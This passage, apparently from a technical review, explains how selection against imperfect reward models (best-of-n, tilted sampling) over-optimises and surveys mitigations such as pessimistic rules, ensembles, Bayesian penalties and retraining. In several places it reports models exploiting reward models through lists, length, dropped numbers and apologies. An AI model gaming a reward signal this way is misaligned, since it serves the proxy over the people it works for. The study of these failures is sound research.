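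Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the errors the team introduced. With a perfectly accurate simulator, best-of-75 finished safely in 49.8% of episodes, which is less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators. Even the accurate score covers only the next five control steps, so it is an imperfect guide to the whole task.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every action that the simulator predicted would be unsafe. With noisy object positions, 95 decisions still led to an unsafe action when the rule chose among 5 candidates, and 161 did when it chose among 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

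### Tempering the base model as well

Reward models sometimes overrate responses that the base model rarely produces. The method of Wang and colleagues described earlier raises each base probability to a power α as well as tilting by the score, so it can suppress these responses if α is above 1.

In the leap-year example, the bad answer, E, has a base probability of 5%. With λ = 1, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts E's share from 33% to 11% and raises average true quality from 1.89 to 1.97. With α = 2 and λ at about 1.55, average quality reaches 2.13, compared with at most 1.89 for tilting alone. Tempering works here because the bad answer is rare, but an α above 1 would also suppress the best answer if that were the rare one.

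Tempering also tends to favour short responses, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens. If each token has a log-probability of about −0.5, a 300-token response has a log-probability 50 nats below that of a 200-token response. Even with α = 1.1, tempering makes the longer response about 150 times less likely relative to the shorter one.

Wang and colleagues choose α and λ using a small set of prompts with labelled responses. They start with both at 1 and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that most increases the average true quality of soft selection. They can add a penalty on large values, because the best result sometimes requires settings that grow without limit. The method also allows a negative λ, which favours low scores and helps if the reward model is worse than guessing.

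In one of their tests, a model answered multiple-choice questions about images while an artificial reward model made mistakes at a chosen rate. They report that fitting the weights made selection more robust. However, each question had at most five possible answers, so this test can't show what happens when selecting the highest-scoring response from thousands.

Khattar and colleagues used the same fitting method to reweight the safety and progress scores of their robot simulator. They fitted the weights on three labelled cases and tested them on 57 others. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion under soft selection rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell and rule violations increased. A few labelled cases were therefore not enough to improve results reliably.

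### Pessimistic selection

Some rules use only scores when they choose a response, and limit how far they trust the highest ones. The pessimistic rule of Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, is based on a weakness of average error. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of e. A response with a probability of 1/n can have an error as large as e√n, because it adds only

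(1/n) · (e√n)² = e²

to the mean squared error. Best-of-n draws this response at least once about 63% of the time, and will return it if its score is high enough. A reward model with a small average error can therefore cause a loss that grows with √n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that in the worst case, the loss in average quality is at least about 0.17e√n, as long as n isn't too large. If e is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.03 for best-of-16 and 0.13 for best-of-256.

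The alternative is to limit the coverage coefficient, C. For any way of choosing responses, C is how many times more likely a returned response is than under the base model, averaged over the returned responses. If we always return one response whose base probability is 1%, C is 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the returned responses is at most e√C, whatever the value of n.

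The pessimistic rule maximises the average score minus (b/2) · C, where b sets how cautious it is. The solution gives each response the probability

P(y) · max(0, (S(y) − t) / b)

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice, the rule estimates t from the n draws and then chooses among them at random according to these weights. The weights grow in a straight line above the threshold, while those of tilted sampling grow exponentially.

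In the leap-year example with b = 0.5, the threshold is 1.375. The pessimistic rule returns C 25% of the time, D 49% and E 26%, and its average true quality is 2.23. Tilted sampling with the same average score returns E 38% of the time and has an average true quality of 1.88. If E's score rises from 4 to 6, the pessimistic rule's average quality drops to 1.98. The same change lowered the average quality of tilted sampling with λ = 1 to 1.29.

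Huang and colleagues prove that their rule achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, and that the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. The loss is at most proportional to e√C, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy we want to match. This requires the base model to already produce good responses reasonably often, so that C is not too large. Best-of-n with an ideal n can match this guarantee only under a stricter coverage condition.

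A worst-case guarantee can still be weak. With e = 0.05 and C = 100, e√C is 0.5, which is half of a 0-to-1 scale. The rule also needs a value for b. If b is too large, the rule loses much of the benefit of a good reward model, and if b is close to zero, it behaves like best-of-n. The best b depends on e and C, which we can't estimate without labels. It may also be too early to reject best-of-n on theoretical grounds, since Sriraman and Block (2026) re-examine the case against it under different assumptions in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

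*Best-of-Majority* (2026) uses a different precaution for cases when a system can submit k answers and only the best one counts. It discards answers that appear rarely among the n draws, then submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. With many leap-year draws and a 10% cutoff, this would remove E and return D. It would also remove a correct answer that the base model rarely produces, and it works only for answers that can repeat exactly, such as the final number in a maths problem.

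### Stopping early from unlabelled scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a way to estimate when wrong answers will start to win, using only the scores for one problem:

1. Draw some responses and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
3. Assume that the distribution with the higher mean contains the correct answers and the other contains the wrong ones.
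4. If the supposedly wrong answers have the larger variance, use the turnover formula from earlier to estimate n*, where the highest correct and wrong scores are level.
5. Stop at n* if it is smaller than the planned n.

With the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward model from the RewardBench 2 project, early stopping saved 32% of the samples at a planned n of 8,192 and raised accuracy from 0.343 to 0.350. The accuracy gain is small, so the main benefit is drawing fewer samples.

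The assumption in step 3 failed in 11.1% of the paper's cases, where wrong answers had the higher mean score. The rule would swap the two groups in these cases even if it fitted both distributions perfectly. In most of them, about 9.7% of the total, wrong answers also had the larger variance, so the rule would not stop even though selection already did harm at n = 2. In the other 1.4%, correct answers had the larger variance, so the rule would stop early even though a large enough n would help.

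The fitted groups may also have nothing to do with correctness. A Skywork reward model's scores for correct answers, described earlier, had a long tail on the low side. Two normal distributions can fit such scores with a narrow one near the top and a wide one below, and the rule stops when it finds that pattern. It could therefore stop early on a problem where every answer is correct. This would do no harm on that problem, but it shows that we can't use a good fit to tell which answers are right.

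n* is very sensitive to small errors in the fit. With a gap of 3.1 between the means, n* is about 1,800 if the standard deviations differ by 0.8, and about 50 if they differ by 1.1. It also tends to be well above the best n. In the earlier normal model for the same Skywork reward model, accuracy at n* has already fallen 11 points from its peak.

### Best-of-Tails

The pessimistic rule doesn't specify how cautious to be. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the level of caution based on the shape of the score distribution. They argue that aggressive selection works better when rewards have a light tail, because extreme scores often belong to unusually good responses. If the tail is heavy, extreme scores are more likely to be mistakes, so caution is better.

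The method estimates the tail's heaviness with a Hill estimator and uses the result to set a penalty called the Tsallis divergence. For a distribution q and a parameter a, this divergence is

(E[(q(y)/P(y))^a] − 1) / (a − 1)

where E is the average over the base model's responses. As a approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence, which leads to the exponential weights of tilted sampling. At a = 2 it equals C − 1, which leads to the straight-line weights of the pessimistic rule. In between, at a = 1.5, the weight of a response grows with the square of its score above a threshold. Changing a therefore changes how strongly the highest scores dominate.

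Hsu and colleagues report better results on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests than methods with a fixed level of caution, across a range of base models and reward models.

The method works only if the tail of the scores reliably indicates the reward model's errors. The leap-year scores stop at 4 and have no heavy tail, so a rule based on tail shape would allow strong selection even though the top answer is wrong. A good reward model might also give a few excellent responses very high scores, and the method would then limit selection of the responses it should choose.

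A Hill estimate from a small sample is also imprecise. With a power-law tail, its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of top scores used. With the top 6 of 64 draws, the standard error is about 40% of the estimate. The estimate changes if we add a constant to every score, so the way the method normalises the scores affects how strongly it selects.

### Are unlabelled scores enough?

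In principle, we can't determine how strongly to select from scores alone. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have scores centred on 2 and half have scores centred on 0. The higher group could be correct with one reward model and wrong with another. The scores look identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only scores must treat them the same way, and it will do badly in one of them. Such rules can work only if, in practice, the higher group is correct much more often than it is wrong.

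Gui and colleagues tested how well three measurements predict where a cap on n will help. They split the data for each of 65 pairings of reward model and task into two halves. For nine of the 130 halves, the cap chosen on that half clearly improved accuracy on the other. Eight of these nine came from programming problems.

The table gives each predictor's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen half where the cap helped has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen half where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Average precision measures how well the highest-risk predictions pick out the nine cases, and guessing gives about 0.07.

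| Predictor | Needs labels? | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy among the top four responses | Yes | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 |
| Spread of scores in the tail | No | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 |

Both labelled measurements worked very well, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. The spread of the scores was no use. Its AUC is below 0.5, which would suggest that a wide spread is a good sign, but the interval includes 0.5, so we can't conclude that either.

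The high AUCs may not carry over to other tasks, because they are based on only nine positive cases, most from one kind of task. The two labelled measurements were also much worse at predicting the size of the gain from the cap, with rank correlations of only about 0.25.

This result is evidence against using score spread as a warning, but it doesn't directly test Best-of-Tails or the mixture rule. Best-of-Tails uses the shape of the tail, which can be heavy or light at any spread. It also changes how a response is chosen, whereas the experiment tested only whether a smaller n would help. The mixture rule estimates two means and two variances for each problem, so its stopping point can vary by problem, while the experiment used one prediction for each half of the prompts. The pools were also small for either rule, since 32 responses contain very few extreme scores.

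Gui and colleagues did not compare their cap with Best-of-Tails or the pessimistic rule. They explain that their data lacked the normalised rewards that Best-of-Tails needs and the base-model probabilities that they say the pessimistic rule needs. We can't say which method is best until someone runs all three on the same labelled pools.

A modest number of labels may be enough for a basic safety check. Suppose we label the four highest-scoring responses and four random responses to each of 100 prompts, for 800 labels in total. The difference in accuracy between the two groups then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. We would usually detect a problem if the top responses were 10 points less accurate than the random ones, but we could easily miss a gap of 3 points.

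### Choosing n for one labelled pool

Suppose we have 400 maths prompts, each with 32 scored and verified responses. We split the prompts in half, rank each prompt's responses from lowest score (position 1) to highest (position 32), and calculate the share of correct responses at each position.

| Position | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 20% | 20% |
| 9–16 | 40% | 40% |
| 17–24 | 60% | 55% |
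| 25–30 | 70% | 70% |
| 31–32 | 40% | 50% |

Accuracy rises with score until the last two positions, where it drops. The pool formula turns these figures into the accuracy of best-of-n:

| n | First half | Second half | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 58.0% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
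| 8 | 56.0% | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| 16 | 47.2% | 54.8% | 51.0% |
| 32 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Accuracy on the first half peaks at n = 4. On the second half, which played no part in that choice, best-of-4 is 10 points more accurate than best-of-32. Accuracy on the second half peaks at n = 6, and on the first half best-of-6 beats best-of-32 by 18 points. Capping n therefore improves accuracy by 14 points on average. With 400 prompts, the standard error of that average would be roughly 3 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

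Gui and colleagues' trigger would have missed this. The top four responses are correct 55% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, above the pool average in both, so their procedure would have kept n = 32. When we have the whole curve, it is better to choose n directly from it and check the gain on prompts that we didn't use to choose n.

Over all prompts, accuracy is highest at n = 5, and HedgeTune's equation gives a similar value of 5.2. But accuracy at n = 4 is only 0.2 points lower, a difference far too small to measure reliably with this pool. n = 4 is the better choice because it needs a fifth fewer responses and is less likely to pick the overrated responses with the highest scores.

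## Changing the scores or the reward model

Capping n makes overrated responses less likely to win, but it doesn't lower their scores. We can also try to correct the scores. Some corrections change only the spacing between scores, which can help tilted sampling but not best-of-n. Others change the ranking, so they can help both.

### Rescaling one reward model's scores

Raising E's score to 6 in the leap-year answers made tilted sampling worse than no selection at all. The table shows three ways to reduce E's lead. Tilted sampling uses λ = 1 except in the last row, where λ is 3 because quantiles only range from 0 to 1.

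| Change | New scores, A to E | E's share, tilted | Average quality, tilted | Average quality, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 78% | 1.29 | 2.11 |
| Cap at 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 33% | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| Log-sigmoid | −3.05, −2.13, −1.31, −0.69, −0.05 | 21% | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| Quantiles | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 18% | 1.93 | 2.11 |

All three changes keep the answers in the same order, so best-of-4 returns E as often as before.

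These changes use no information about whether E is good. If E's score were accurate and its true quality were 6, the log-sigmoid change would lower the average quality under tilted sampling from 5.20 to 2.94.

The log-sigmoid row follows Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(S − S_ref), where S_ref is the reference's score. By Bayes' rule, multiplying each response's base probability by its probability of being good, then renormalising, gives the distribution of good responses. Tilted sampling with λ = 1 does this if we replace the score with

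log σ(S − S_ref)

In the table, D is the reference. Well below the reference, the new score rises almost as fast as the old one, but above it the new score flattens out and never exceeds zero. Tilting with λ = 1 therefore multiplies E's probability by at most twice the factor it applies to D's, however high E's old score is.

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Tilting by the original scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although a reward model probably can't distinguish the two reliably. Tilting by the transformed scores multiplies it by only about 1.01.

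The reference has to be specific to the prompt, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. Wang and colleagues suggest the 85th percentile of the base model's scores for that prompt. When they used zero as the reference for every prompt, training gave worse results than with the original scores.

With prompt-specific references, reinforcement learning on the transformed scores beat training on the original scores at every KL divergence tested. The trained models also relied less on lists and on stock advice to consult a professional. Other language models judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show directly what people would prefer.

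### Adding two reward models' scores

Transforming the scores of two reward models before adding them can change which response wins best-of-n. Suppose one model scores helpfulness, the other scores accuracy, and both give the reference response a score of zero.

| | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Sum of scores | Sum after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 |
| E | 6 | −1 | 5 | −1.32 |

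If we add the original scores, E wins because its extra helpfulness outweighs its poor accuracy. If we transform each score before adding them, D wins. E would still win if we transformed only the sum.

The sum of the transformed scores is the log of the probability that a response is good in both ways, if the two judgements are independent for any given response. That probability is 78% for D (0.88 × 0.88) and 27% for E (0.998 × 0.27). *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of plain sums, in which several slightly positive scores can offset one critically low score.

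Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using best-of-n with n up to 191. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the median ordinary response on both measures. Adding the transformed scores gave more successes than the best weighted sum of the original scores. They attribute the gain mainly to a better balance between the two goals, since there was little over-optimisation to prevent at these modest KL divergences.

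### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models trained for the same purpose, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus c times the variance between the models. The table shows the results of all three methods for three reward models, with c = 0.5.

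| | Three scores | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| E, one model misled | 6.0, 2.0, 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| E, all models misled | 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

If only one of the three models overrates E, the average still ranks E above D, but the minimum and the variance penalty rank D above E. If all three overrate E, every method ranks E above D. The minimum and the variance penalty also require the models' scores to have the same zero point for each prompt, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

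Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

With ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, using the minimum score or the variance penalty led to no over-optimisation, with or without flipped labels. Using the average score led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped. At the largest n, ensembles improved the gold score over single models by up to about 30% without flipped labels and up to about 75% with them. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

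*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. The team pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each model into five reward models with different seeds. They could then compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones.

The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But two models with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, on both summarisation and helpfulness. On summarisation, the responses that a single 3-billion-parameter model selected beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. Averaging usually did as well as more cautious ways of combining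 scores. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the results, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

### Why shared errors survive

Averaging more models removes only the errors that differ between them. If half of the error variance is common to all the models and the other half is independent, averaging five models leaves 60% of the original variance, and averaging any number leaves at least 50%.

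*Helping or Herding?* found several errors that every ensemble member shared. After reinforcement learning with the helpfulness ensemble, about half of the responses were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced their chances of containing an error.

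Disagreement between the members didn't reveal these problems. Far from the training data, models trained on the same comparisons can all extend a weak pattern in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, so the variance penalty is small even though the error is large. Random label flips, like those of Coste and colleagues, don't consistently favour features such as length or lists, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers.

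Several later papers tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and, in reinforcement learning, reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that favoured ensembles with small sets of added weights over those with only separate output layers. It also describes newer reward models that send each input to specialised parts of the network, which can make them slower to run. These ensembles still need diverse members, and members that share most of their weights may also share most of their errors.

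### Bayesian reward models

A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* by considering other weights that would fit the training data almost as well as the trained ones. They represent these weights with a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution around the trained weights that is wider in directions where the data constrain the weights less. To keep the calculation manageable, they apply it only to a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

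For each response, this gives a variance v that measures how much the score S would change under other plausible weights. The selected response is the one with the highest S − k√v or S − kv, where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose D scores 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and E scores 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With k = 1, the first formula gives 2.7 for D and 2.5 for E, so D is selected. If E's standard deviation were also 0.3, its value would be 3.7 and E would be selected.

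Yang and colleagues tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. The penalties improved results considerably, and the two formulas performed about equally well.

The method detects responses whose scores are poorly determined by the training data, but not a bias that the training labels consistently support. If labelers usually preferred polished answers, the data would clearly support a high score for polish, and E could receive a high score with little uncertainty.

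Yang and colleagues also combine the penalty with an ensemble, assuming that the members' errors are independent. Under this assumption, the standard deviation of the average of five equally uncertain models is 45% of one model's. If the models share errors, the real uncertainty is larger and the penalty is too small.

### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on. The new score is

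S − c · (prediction error)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the pessimistic rule described earlier, which limits how far selection can move the output overall, this method gives each response its own penalty.

They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on GSM8K and on two other sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

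| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. So even with the penalty, one still needs to check whether the reward model is useful on the task.

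Some of the gain may come from the answer format. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should score far above 1.7%. The reward model therefore probably selected many responses without a usable final answer. In one GSM8K example, the response it ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved that response down to 996th place, but a simple format check might also have caught it.

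A more accurate predictor isn't necessarily better at spotting unfamiliar responses. Larger predictors matched the reward model's representations more closely in training but led to slightly worse answers being selected, probably because they could also match the representations of unfamiliar responses. The choice of representation mattered more than predictor size. With the same penalty weight, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor was trained on the reward model's representations and 74.9% when it was trained on those of a random network.

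A wrong answer can avoid the penalty if it looks ordinary. E might resemble thousands of fluent explanations in the training data, so the network could predict its representation accurately. The penalty can also rule out a correct answer that uses an unusual method.

### Retraining on high-scoring responses

When all the reward models make the same error on a response that resembles their training data, checking for disagreement or unfamiliarity will not reliably reveal it, but labels can if they cover the responses that selection is likely to return.

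Ordinary preference data contain few such responses. Suppose each training pair consists of two random responses to the same prompt. Among 46,000 pairs, about 915 would include a response from the top 1% of scores for its prompt, but only about five would compare two such responses. Best-of-256 draws at least two responses from the top 1% about 73% of the time, so it often depends on comparisons that are very rare in the reward model's training data.

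*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much tilted sampling depends on the highest-scoring responses when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ = 10, the top 10% of responses receive 63% of the probability and the bottom half less than 1%. In the paper's model, a score can come close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence if it ranks the top 10% correctly and keeps bad responses out of that group, even if it misranks the rest.

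Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, as Gui and colleagues show, so the number of labels we need depends on n. The table shows how many responses we would have to label to get 400 in the top 1/n.

| n | Share of responses in the top 1/n | Labels if we choose at random | Labels if we score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3% | 6,400 | 400 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 25,600 | 400 |
| 256 | 0.4% | 102,400 | 400 |

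Scoring first saves labels, but we must still generate and score as many responses as the third column shows. If the 400 labelled responses come from different prompts, we can estimate the share of correct answers with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Retraining may need more labels, though probably fewer than the about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues needed to train a useful reward model from scratch.

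A retraining round could work as follows:

1. Draw a large pool from the current base model and score it.
2. Choose responses from the top 1/n, plus a random sample of the rest.
3. Have people or a checking program label them without seeing the scores, including comparisons between top responses.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels together with the old data.
5. Score a pool for new prompts and label its top responses.

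Step 5 matters because lowering the scores of one kind of bad response can move another kind to the top. The labels in step 3 need to come from outside the reward model, since labels based on its scores would repeat its errors.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that developers often sample several responses from one model and have a person or another model pick the preferred and rejected ones. It cites earlier work in which pairing the best response with the worst improved reward-model training. Such pairs are easy to label, but they don't teach a reward model to separate two high-scoring responses.

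Stronger models can supply excellent responses more easily, but a reward model trained on those responses may learn their style instead of what makes them good. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, another language model looks for differences between the two highest-scoring responses and turns them into new criteria.

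The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rubrics beat a stronger Qwen model of the same size.

| Rubrics | General prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four varied pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 34.4% |

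The results support using better responses to refine the rubrics, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the initial rubrics and judged the winners, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Simply training the model to imitate great responses gave a win rate of 35.9% on general prompts, so rubrics had only a modest advantage there.

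*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies which pairs are most worth labelling and tests the resulting reward models with best-of-8. Eight draws include a response from the top 1% only about 8% of the time, so this test gives little information about selection at large n. The paper scores the selected responses with two other reward models, so the results don't show whether people would agree.

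### When the base model changes

If we train the leap-year model until it matches the tilted distribution with λ = 1, E's probability rises from 5% to 33%. Best-of-4 then returns E 80% of the time, compared with 19% before training, and lowers average quality from 1.89 to 1.40. An n that was safe for the old base model is now harmful, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

The top of the new distribution may also contain responses that the old base model almost never produced. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to apologies. The language model produced more and more of them during training, until the run collapsed. The paper proposes updating the reward model with information from the language model as it changes.

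Other methods collect new comparisons in each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this process with a gold reward model instead of human labelers. *PILAF* (2025) also draws new pairs from the latest language model, but in one experiment trains the language model on them directly. In that experiment, pairs chosen by best-of-n gave the second-highest average reward, at a KL divergence of about 32 nats. PILAF's sampling method had the best balance between reward and divergence.

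Old labels are still useful for training because a response's quality doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but choosing n again requires a new pool of responses.
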